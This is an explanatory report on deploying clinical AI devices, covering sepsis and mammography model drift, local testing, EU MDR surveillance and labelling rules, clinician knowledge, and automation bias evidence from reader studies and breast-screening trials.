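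Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But its performance still varied a good deal between sites, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, even though each site had tuned the model beforehand.

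| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also shows that prevalence alone does not determine the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct than in Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of its patients without sepsis. Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from specialist referral hospitals. Their patients tend to have more complicated illnesses, and sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is harder to predict than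 sepsis that patients arrive with.

The model's place in the workflow also mattered, because it cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour with no blood count available, compared with 10% at Emory. Better software won't help those patients unless the hospital draws and analyses blood faster.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

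### Updates and drift

A device that suits a hospital when it is installed may not suit it later, because its accuracy can change as patients, equipment, practice or software change. This is called **performance drift**.

A cleared device's performance may change because of another company's product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, describes a regional UK programme where the AI vendor's preset threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, so almost half the women would have had to return for tests. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

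Manufacturers also update the AI, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that cleared mammography products receive regular updates. A new version can be more accurate on average but produce scores that no longer suit the threshold set for the old one, so a hospital that tested only the old version knows rather little about how the new one will perform.

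Google's mammography AI had a similar problem in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report setting its recall threshold using images from 2016 and installing it at 12 screening sites in 2023. Its output did not affect any woman's care. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old threshold was too low for the new images.

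They caught this quickly because they were looking for it and the recall rate had roughly doubled. A slower decline in sensitivity would be much harder to notice, because the mix of women changed considerably from week to week and only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London deployment had a cancer that screening found.

Alerts can also distort the records a hospital would use to check them. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the standard research definition of sepsis relies partly on those orders. A false alarm can then end up in the data as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues raise this risk in their study. However, sepsis rates at their four sites did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small there.

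### Testing a device before use

Each hospital should therefore test a device before relying on it. In local acceptance testing, the hospital first confirms that the software can process its images or records. Blum and colleagues, for example, had to exclude one Swiss site because its mammography machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023. The hospital then runs the device silently, compares the output with the actual diagnoses, sets the threshold, and decides in advance what results would make it switch the device off. It should repeat at least part of this after each significant update.

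Measuring sensitivity is the expensive part, because only patients with the disease count towards it. The number needed for an estimate near 90%, accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139 patients with the disease.

To find 139 patients with the disease, a hospital must test roughly 1,400 people if 10% have it, or about 14,000 if 1% do. The Swiss programme had only 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites over two years. A hospital monitoring the device needs about 85 new patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%, by which time the device will have missed around 17 of them.

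A hospital can save time by testing an AI on stored cases, but the cancers in them are mostly ones its staff found, so testing only on these will overstate the AI's sensitivity. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers detected at screening, their AI had a sensitivity of 91%. When they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months, it was 54%. Human readers did worse than the AI on this second count, with a sensitivity of 44% for the first reader.

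The alert rate is much easier to check because nobody needs to know which patients actually have the disease. If the manufacturer expects the device to flag 10% of patients, a silent run on 1,000 patients will measure the local rate to within about 2 percentage points. This check would have exposed the problems with the Philips machines and the problems in London within days or weeks. An abnormal alert rate is a good reason to stop and investigate, though a device with a normal rate may still flag the wrong patients.

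Many hospitals do little of this. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* assessed two AI deployments at NHS trusts and found that, at launch, local validation and the rules for monitoring or stopping the tools were less complete than data governance and procurement. Lack of time and money is probably part of the reason. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people involved with healthcare AI in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Interviewees said that introducing a tool commonly took many months and could take more than a year, and some feared spending that effort on a product that would never reach routine use. One radiologist called it "wasted working time" to try out a promising application that turned out to be unaffordable.

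### Pooled testing

Ten hospitals could test the same product together, and each would then need to contribute only 14 patients with the disease. A national body could also keep a large collection of images with known outcomes, hidden from manufacturers, and test each new version on it. Most of the cost would then come at the start.

A pooled average can hide poor performance at one hospital. At the common threshold, the Swiss AI had an overall sensitivity of 84%, but only 66% on Philips images. A pooled test therefore has to report results by type of machine and patient, and it needs about 139 patients with the disease in each group that requires a precise result. A stored collection also becomes outdated. Kelly and colleagues included 115,973 women from five screening services in their main analysis, far more than any single hospital could, and their threshold from 2016 still failed in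 2023.

It probably makes sense to measure sensitivity nationally and leave each hospital to check compatibility and the alert rate. Small hospitals could do those checks, but they would be unlikely ever to collect enough cases to measure sensitivity.

### Surveillance and incident reports under the MDR

Article 83 of the MDR requires manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance throughout a device's life and use the data to update its risk analysis, clinical evaluation and instructions. The data sources include complaints, scientific papers, user feedback and follow-up studies. Manufacturers must also write a safety report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. They do not have to measure a device's accuracy at each hospital.

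A faster procedure applies to serious incidents, which are those that led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration, and two days for a serious public health threat. The manufacturer must report the incident if a link with the device is reasonably possible, even if the cause is still uncertain. It must then investigate and, if necessary, correct the device and warn its users.

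Article 88 requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious but could affect the balance of benefit and risk. In principle this rule is the best suited to drift, but it works only if someone reports the individual incidents to the manufacturer.

The MDR does not oblige doctors or hospitals to report suspected serious incidents, but it requires member states to encourage them to do so. Countries can go further, and Germany legally requires professional users to report these incidents. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for hospitals, and the European Society of Radiology has made recommendations on surveillance in radiology.

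### Errors that nobody reports

This reporting system suits a pacemaker that stops, because the failure is obvious and clearly involves the device. If an AI tool and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody notices that day. The patient may be diagnosed a year later, perhaps at another hospital, and someone would have to check the old image and its AI output to discover the error. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the manufacturer hears about it.

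It isn't clear that anybody would call a missed diagnosis an incident. The MDR defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in performance, and a device with a stated sensitivity of 90% is performing as specified when it misses one in ten patients with the condition. If it starts to miss two in ten, no single case will look different, so staff can detect the deterioration only by counting the misses, which usually nobody does. The radiologist who signed the report may also regard the miss as her own mistake, particularly if she accepted a wrong output, and record it as a misdiagnosis without mentioning the software.

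Errors that a human corrects are easier to notice, but staff are even less likely to consider them worth reporting. An ordinary department would have had little reason to write to the manufacturer about the 22 lung cancer patients in LungIMPACT whose X-rays only the human reader called abnormal. Researchers identified those cases by linking the AI results to later diagnoses. A low number of incident reports about an AI device is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

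In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) described a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the device after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The article doesn't identify the review's authors or journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies. The headline also overstates the finding, because a study of how a team built and launched a tool may not describe what happened afterwards, and 12 studies cover only a tiny sample of the hospitals that use AI.

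The claim is still plausible, given what was missing at the two NHS trusts. Hospitals that want to do better also have little research to guide them. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. For now, a hospital would probably learn more about its device than it could from incident reports if it appointed someone to check the alert rate every month and to look up what later happened to a sample of patients the device did not flag.

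## What clinicians are told about a device and what they know

Some unreported errors would be easier to catch if clinicians knew where a device tends to go wrong. The manufacturer often has at least a rough idea, but clinicians can't read the device's technical file. They depend on the **instructions for use**, in which the manufacturer explains what the device is for, how to use it and what its limits are.

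### What the instructions must contain

Section 23 of Annex I of the MDR, in the 2017 text on EUR-Lex, lists the required contents. The items that matter most for AI software are:

- the intended purpose, including the patients, the users and any contraindications (cases in which nobody should use the device)
- the device's "performance characteristics"
- the remaining risks, and what to do if a change in performance could affect safety
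- any special training or qualifications that users need
- how to check that the device is suitable and properly installed
- the date and identifier of the latest revision.

The manufacturer must write all this in terms the intended user can readily understand. It must also ask users to report serious incidents to the company and the national authority.

A clinician who had read and remembered such a document would be fairly well prepared. But section 23 doesn't define "performance characteristics", so a manufacturer could give one overall sensitivity and specificity without breaking them down by scanner or age group. An overall figure would not have shown the Swiss mammography AI's weakness on Philips machines. A manufacturer should list any such weakness it knows about as a limitation, but it can't do this for weaknesses it hasn't looked for.

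The instructions can also fail to reach the user. The manufacturer may supply them electronically under certain conditions, and a buyer of several devices for one site can agree to receive a single copy. That copy may end up with the procurement office or the IT department. The manufacturer still meets the requirements of section 23 even if the doctor using the device has never opened the instructions.

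As an exception, devices in classes I and IIa don't need instructions if people can use them safely without any. An AI device that sometimes misses disease seems unlikely to qualify, since users need to know how often that happens.

### Public safety summaries

A buyer or doctor may want to read about a device before the hospital has it. If the manufacturer has a website, section 23 requires it to publish the relevant safety and performance information there and keep it up to date. For implantable and class III devices, Article 32 also requires a summary of safety and clinical performance. The summary covers the intended patients, the clinical evaluation, the alternatives, the remaining risks, and the training users should have. A notified body validates it, and anyone can read it in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices.

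This summary would be close to what a clinician needs, but AI products are rarely in class III. Chest X-ray tools such as qXR and Annalise are in lower classes, so their manufacturers don't have to write one.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would narrow the duty further. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* says the duty would apply only to devices whose technical documentation a notified body must assess. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, notes an exemption for well-established devices. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament plans to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

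### Intended use statements

The shortest account of a device's limits is the intended use statement, in which the manufacturer sums up the device's intended purpose. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) studied these statements in *How AI should be used in radiology*. In 2022 they asked the manufacturers of 203 CE-marked AI products for radiology to supply or confirm their statements. They received 157 statements, of which 139 remained after they removed duplicates and discontinued products.

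The MDR's definition of intended purpose doesn't say exactly what a statement of it should include, so the researchers checked each statement for six items from international standards.

| Item | Share of the 139 statements that included it |
|---|---|
| Part of the body | 83% |
| How the product works | 83% |
| Disease or medical indication | 64% |
| Intended users | 58% |
| Patient population | 21% |
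| Setting in which to use it | 17% |

Only seven statements had all six items, and the other 132 (95%) were incomplete. More than half had three items or fewer. One company described its product only as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital could not tell from this whether the product was for children, or whether it was for a screening programme or an emergency department.

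Some statements were also ambiguous. Fifty-six included disclaimers, and in 13 the disclaimer contradicted the claim. One manufacturer wrote that its chest X-ray tool listed and located suspected findings but was "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". It is unclear how a doctor would use such a list other than for diagnosis. A disclaimer like this may help the manufacturer in a dispute without helping the person reading the X-ray.

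The 95% figure is less serious than it sounds. A mammography tool is obviously for breast imaging, mostly in women, even if its short statement doesn't say so, and the full instructions may include what the statement omits. However, the manufacturers of 46 products didn't reply, and their statements were probably no better.

The study is also becoming dated, because 107 of the 139 products still relied on the old directive. The other 32 give some hint of what the new law changed. Their manufacturers named the patients (31% of statements, compared with 18% under the directive) and the users (72% compared with 54%) more often, but the disease less often (53% compared with 67%). With so few products, chance could explain any of these differences. None of the nine statements for products in class IIb, the highest class in the sample, mentioned the setting.

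### What the public can find out

Manufacturers may publish more than the statement. In January 2023, another research team checked this for the 14 radiology products then listed in class IIb under the MDR. They searched the Eudamed database, open-access papers with a co-author from the company, and company websites, spending up to ten minutes on each website. They then tried to answer 55 questions about each product, scoring one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero for missing information.

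The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%. Annalise had the second-highest score, 56.4%. The biggest gaps concerned the training data, ethical issues such as consent and monitoring for bias, and limits on where and for whom a hospital should use the product. Ten products had published accuracy results, but only two had any information about which companies' scanners produced the training images. Half had no public caveats about use. Only one manufacturer, Oxipit, discussed the harm a wrong diagnosis could cause, and it considered that harm negligible.

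The 29% score is only a rough measure of how much of the information clinicians need is available to them. Every question counted equally, including whether the company had consulted an ethics board, which is of little use to a doctor looking at an image. A single researcher did the scoring, and paying customers may receive documents that the public can't see. But the missing caveats are a serious gap, because a hospital would need them to avoid using a product on the wrong patients.

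More recent evidence comes from the US, where the FDA publishes summary reports on the AI devices it has cleared. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined whether these reports contain evidence on six qualities, including fairness between patient groups, performance across different hospitals, and usability. They screened 1,105 reports from 2021 to 2025 and analysed 519. No report covered all six qualities, and 24.7% covered none.

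That last figure makes the reports look better than they are, because the researchers had already excluded 586 reports that contained no relevant evidence. With those included, 714 of the 1,105 reports (65%) had nothing on any of the six qualities, and only 136 (12%) had evidence on usability. Among the analysed reports, the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. Salih and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 692 cleared devices in which 81.6% of the reports did not give the patients' ages, so a hospital could not tell from those reports whether a device suits teenagers.

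The search relied on keywords, although the team also manually reviewed reports that contained none, and manufacturers may have done tests that they didn't describe in their summaries. The study also can't show how good European documents are. But it gives little reason to think that the problem has gone away since 2023. FDA summaries are at least available for scrutiny, whereas the MDR requires no public summary for most European AI products.

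### What the surveys found

The most cited figures on what clinicians know come from *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024), a survey of members of the European Society of Radiology. The society emailed about 28,000 people between January and March 2024, and 572 (2%) completed the survey. The respondents included 350 radiologists, 87 trainee radiologists and 84 radiographers, who take the images.

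One question asked respondents whether they were familiar with the classification of the certified AI tools they used under the medical device rules, and with the requirements for post-market surveillance. Of the 274 people who used AI in clinical practice, 79 (29%) said they were, compared with 31 (10%) of the 298 who did not use it.

The 10% is probably too low, because the analysis counts the 152 respondents who said they had never used such tools as unfamiliar with the rules. If all 152 were in the non-user group, 31 of the remaining 146 respondents (21%) were familiar with the rules. Another 141 respondents said they didn't know the classification or didn't know the surveillance requirements, so some of them may have known the other.

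A larger bias runs in the opposite direction. With a 2% response rate, the people who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. They also rated their own familiarity with the rules, and nobody checked whether those who felt familiar could explain them. True familiarity among European radiology staff could well be below 29%, but the survey can't show by how much.

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), the society's later consensus paper, repeats the 29% and 10% figures, so it does not independently confirm them. Its panel of 14 experts agreed that imaging professionals don't know enough about the rules or their own duties. The panel also wanted manufacturers to show users a device's baseline accuracy, with the margin of uncertainty, on the platform used to monitor it. The MDR already requires performance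 figures in the instructions, so the panel evidently thought users needed to see them somewhere more prominent.

Evidence from other professions is thin. Ratkevičiūtė and Aliukonis (2025) interviewed 16 family doctors in Lithuania for *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare*. They generally welcomed AI for routine tasks but worried about its reliability, bias and data privacy, and the researchers concluded that the doctors needed structured training. The interviews identify doctors' worries, but the sample is too small to show how common each one is. The European survey included radiographers, but its familiarity figures combine them with doctors. Neither study looked at nurses, who on many wards would be the first to see an alert.

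### The law, AI in general and the device at hand

A clinician may know the law on AI devices, how AI works in general, or how a particular device fails. They can know any one of these without knowing the others.

The 29% and 10% measure self-reported knowledge of the law. This knowledge is useful to people who buy a device, check its certificate or report an incident. It is much less useful to a radiologist reading scans, who could know every deadline in the MDR without knowing which cancers her software tends to miss.

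Knowledge of AI in general is more practical, and includes knowing that prevalence and software updates affect a device's results. The AI Act's rules on AI literacy partly concern this knowledge. The European survey didn't test it, but 72% of respondents said they wanted teaching on the advantages and limitations of AI, and 62% on its clinical use. The Lithuanian interviews were also about AI in general, mainly the doctors' opinions of it.

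At the bedside, clinicians most need to know how a particular device fails, so that they can tell when to distrust its output. Neither study measured this knowledge. A hospital could do so quite cheaply by asking everyone who uses a device which patients it is and isn't for, how often its alerts are wrong, what it tends to miss, and whom to call if it seems to be malfunctioning. The results would probably be more useful than another survey on the MDR.

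Experience with the device is a poor substitute for being told how well it performs. Staff see its false alarms every day but rarely hear about the patients it missed. They may know that the device raises too many alerts without knowing that it also misses four in ten of the patients it should find.

Clinicians also seem to get little of their information from manufacturers. When Zanardo and colleagues asked how people kept up with AI, 75% named conferences, 67% scientific papers and 42% colleagues, while few mentioned vendors. These are reasonable ways to follow the field, but they are less reliable for learning about the version of a product that the hospital installed last month.

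### A device sheet for a ward

A hospital could put the essential facts on one page and link to it from the screen where the output appears. The sheet below is for an invented sepsis alert on a surgical ward. The alert's accuracy is similar to what some US hospitals found with the updated Epic model, but a real hospital would have to use its own figures, and its clinicians would have to agree on the instructions.

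| Sepsis alert, version 4.2 | Surgical ward, reviewed June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intended patients | Adults staying on this ward. An alert is a prompt to examine the patient. It is not a diagnosis. |
| Excluded patients | Anyone under 18, and pregnant women. The manufacturer has not tested the device on them. |
| Threshold | The device alerts at a score of 35 or more. We chose this using our own patients' records. |
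| Accuracy here | Among 1,000 patients, about 40 develop sepsis. The device alerts for 24 of them and misses 16. It also alerts for about 58 patients without sepsis, so roughly 7 in 10 alerts are false. |
| Known failures | Scores are unreliable until the first blood count is back. They can be too low if staff enter observations late. |
| Alert, but the patient looks well | Examine the patient and repeat the observations. Don't start treatment on the score alone. |
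| No alert, but the patient looks ill | Disregard the score and call the doctor, as you would if we had no device. |
| Something seems wrong with the device | Call the named device lead, who can switch it off, and report the incident. |

The row for a sick patient without an alert is probably the most important. Suppose a nurse looks at a patient and thinks there is a 30% chance of sepsis. The device stays silent for 40% of patients with sepsis and 94% of those without it. If its errors are unrelated to what she has noticed, the chance after no alert is

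(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.94) ≈ 15%.

She has some reason to be less worried, but 15% is far too high for her to rule out sepsis. For a patient who looks well and has only a 1% chance of sepsis, an alert raises that chance to about 9%. That is enough to justify an examination, but not antibiotics without one. Few nurses will do this calculation during a shift, so the conclusion has to be on the sheet in plain words.

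No single organisation can fill in the whole sheet. The intended and excluded patients should come from the instructions for use, the threshold and accuracy from the hospital's own tests, and the known failures from both. Only the hospital can decide what staff should do when the output conflicts with their judgement, because that depends on who is on duty and how quickly a doctor can come. Judging by the statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues collected, the hospital will often have to look beyond the intended use statement to fill in the patient rows, or ask the manufacturer. It should do this before it switches the device on, in case the manufacturer can't answer either.

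A sheet also has drawbacks. A ward with ten AI devices would need ten sheets, and staff might not read any of them. Staff may assume that a short list of known failures is complete, so the sheet should distinguish between patients for whom the device has performed badly and patients on whom nobody has tested it. Someone has to revise the sheet after every software update. Staff who know what is on it may still follow a wrong output when they are busy.

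## How clinicians act on wrong outputs, and what training changes

A clinician who has read the device sheet still has to recognise wrong outputs. She may accept a wrong output, or dismiss a correct one because she has seen so many false alarms. After a few years of using the device, she may also have lost some of the skill she needs to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

### Why people follow wrong outputs and ignore correct ones

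Automation bias comes largely from people trying to save effort. Checking an output takes time and the device is usually right, so people gradually check less. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because the device didn't prompt her. It also says that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make the bias more likely. People defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An endoscopist can judge a box around a suspected polyp in a second or two, but checking a suggested diagnosis can take almost as much thought as making one.

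The bias also occurs in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

The opposite problem is algorithmic aversion, where people reject information because it comes from a machine. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues may contain an example. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 50 physicians in the trial worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a large language model. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those with GPT-4 evidently failed to use much of what it could have told them. The trial didn't test why,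 and either distrust or poor prompting could explain it.

Alert fatigue can develop even in someone who trusted the device at first. Only about 12% of the original Epic sepsis model's alerts were correct, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the time. Each dismissal saves her a few minutes and usually has no bad consequence, so the habit grows. Alerts can also be unpleasant. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that some doctors in a Norwegian trial found the device's sound signal disturbing.

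Deskilling takes longer and has a different cause. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes it to the loss of independent practice that comes with automation. Pedersen and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study in which endoscopists' gaze travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking polyps for them. The endoscopists may have been searching less, which may be part of how deskilling occurs.

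### A model of joint accuracy

A simple formula shows how much these problems matter:

joint accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here *a* is the device's accuracy, *R* is the clinician's accuracy when the device is right, and *W* is the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. A hypothetical clinician is right 82% of the time on her own. With the device, she is right in 95% of the cases it gets right (*R*) and 45% of the cases it gets wrong (*W*). The last column of the table shows what would happen if she became better at spotting the device's errors.

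| Device accuracy | Joint accuracy if W = 45% | Joint accuracy if W = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 74% | 82% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 86% |

With a 70% accurate device, the original pair is less accurate than the clinician alone. The device must be 74% accurate to break even, because her accuracy rises 13 percentage points when it is right and falls 37 when it is wrong. Raising W, her accuracy when the device is wrong, to 65% lowers the break-even point to about 57%. If the device is 90% accurate, the same increase in W improves joint accuracy as much as raising the device's accuracy to 94%. Staff who notice errors therefore help most in hospitals where the device performs worse on local patients than in the manufacturer's tests.

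Automation bias lowers W, while aversion and alert fatigue lower R. Deskilling lowers the clinician's unaided accuracy and probably W too. Deskilling can make a device look better than it is. If the clinician's unaided accuracy falls to 76% and nothing else changes, the break-even point drops from 74% to 62%, although no patient is better off.

Training that makes clinicians more suspicious of a device can also improve their accuracy when it is wrong (W) while reducing their accuracy when it is right (R). If W rises from 45% to 65% but R falls from 95% to 92%, joint accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3% with the 90% accurate device and rises from 80% to about 84% with the 70% accurate one. A trial that measures only how well people resist wrong advice can therefore make harmful training look successful.

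Real data fit the formula reasonably well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

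| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Physician right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

CORA was right often enough that the gains easily outweighed the losses. The table also shows, as the invented example does not, that the physicians were less accurate on the questions CORA got wrong even before they saw its answer, presumably because those questions were harder. This makes clinicians less able to catch the device's errors. But they also have fewer correct answers to change to wrong ones on those questions, which lowers the break-even point to about 53% in this study.

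### Experiments with wrong outputs

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

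| Readers | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Sánchez rightly objects to treating these figures as an estimate for real clinics. A device that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Readers also saw a suggestion on the screen in both columns, so the figures don't show how they would have done unaided.

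In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which falsely marked aneurysms on some of them. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Their resistance is encouraging, though each experience group was very small.

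Errors of omission can be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. The unmarked screen apparently reassured them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this result is also weak evidence of how often such misses happen in practice.

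Harm is much rarer in studies where the AI makes fewer errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 readings (0.6%). Of those, 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or about one in ten of the AI's wrong predictions. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), put the frequency of automation bias at about 7%. It found no increase in frequency under time pressure, though the researchers suspect they had too few cases to detect one. Time pressure did draw people closer to the wrong output.

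Clinicians are also swayed by wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, with roughly twice the odds of a correct final decision. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. A fair assessment of automation bias should therefore compare it with the deference doctors already show each other.

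### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The strongest evidence in favour of clinical AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

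| MASAI result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the most useful line in the table for judging automation bias, because more of them should have appeared if radiologists had missed cancers by relying on the AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 12% fewer, although the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The radiologists also did 44% less reading work. Sánchez cautions that the trial covered one national programme and one AI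 system, and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

PRAIM tested a different arrangement in routine German screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The AI, made by Vara, tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these without any mark on the image. An alert appeared only if she called the examination normal, showing her the suspicious area and prompting her to reconsider.

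After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The share of women called back for tests was no higher in the AI group. The safety net showed an alert in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest, so the control group ended up with more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The corrections held up in several checks, but the main result depends on them much more than MASAI's does. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Much of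 the increase came from very early cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with AI support (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (2.3 per 10,000). The lower rate might reflect automation bias, with the normal tag making radiologists less careful. But the groups are hard to compare because radiologists chose which software to use, and they recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, that would mean about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted an alert.

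### Why screening may have gone well

The conditions of use may explain why the screening results look so much better than the experiments. The AI had a narrow task, and a radiologist could check a marked area quickly. Alerts were also rare. The German safety net appeared in only about one examination in 117. Only 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, a worse record than the original Epic sepsis model's, yet radiologists still accepted almost half of them. Clinicians can probably tolerate a false alarm every hundred or so examinations much more easily than several in a shift.

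The German programme also had human checks. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer and saw its results. If either radiologist found an examination suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. So if automation bias led one radiologist to miss a cancer that the other had noticed, the examination still went to the conference.

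Both programmes followed a set protocol. In Germany, Vara's thresholds had been calibrated on German screening data beforehand, the company monitored the predictions live, and every radiologist who used the AI viewer was first trained on what its tags and alerts meant. Most mammograms in MASAI's AI group had only one human reader, so double reading of every image does not seem essential if the AI reliably identifies those that need it.

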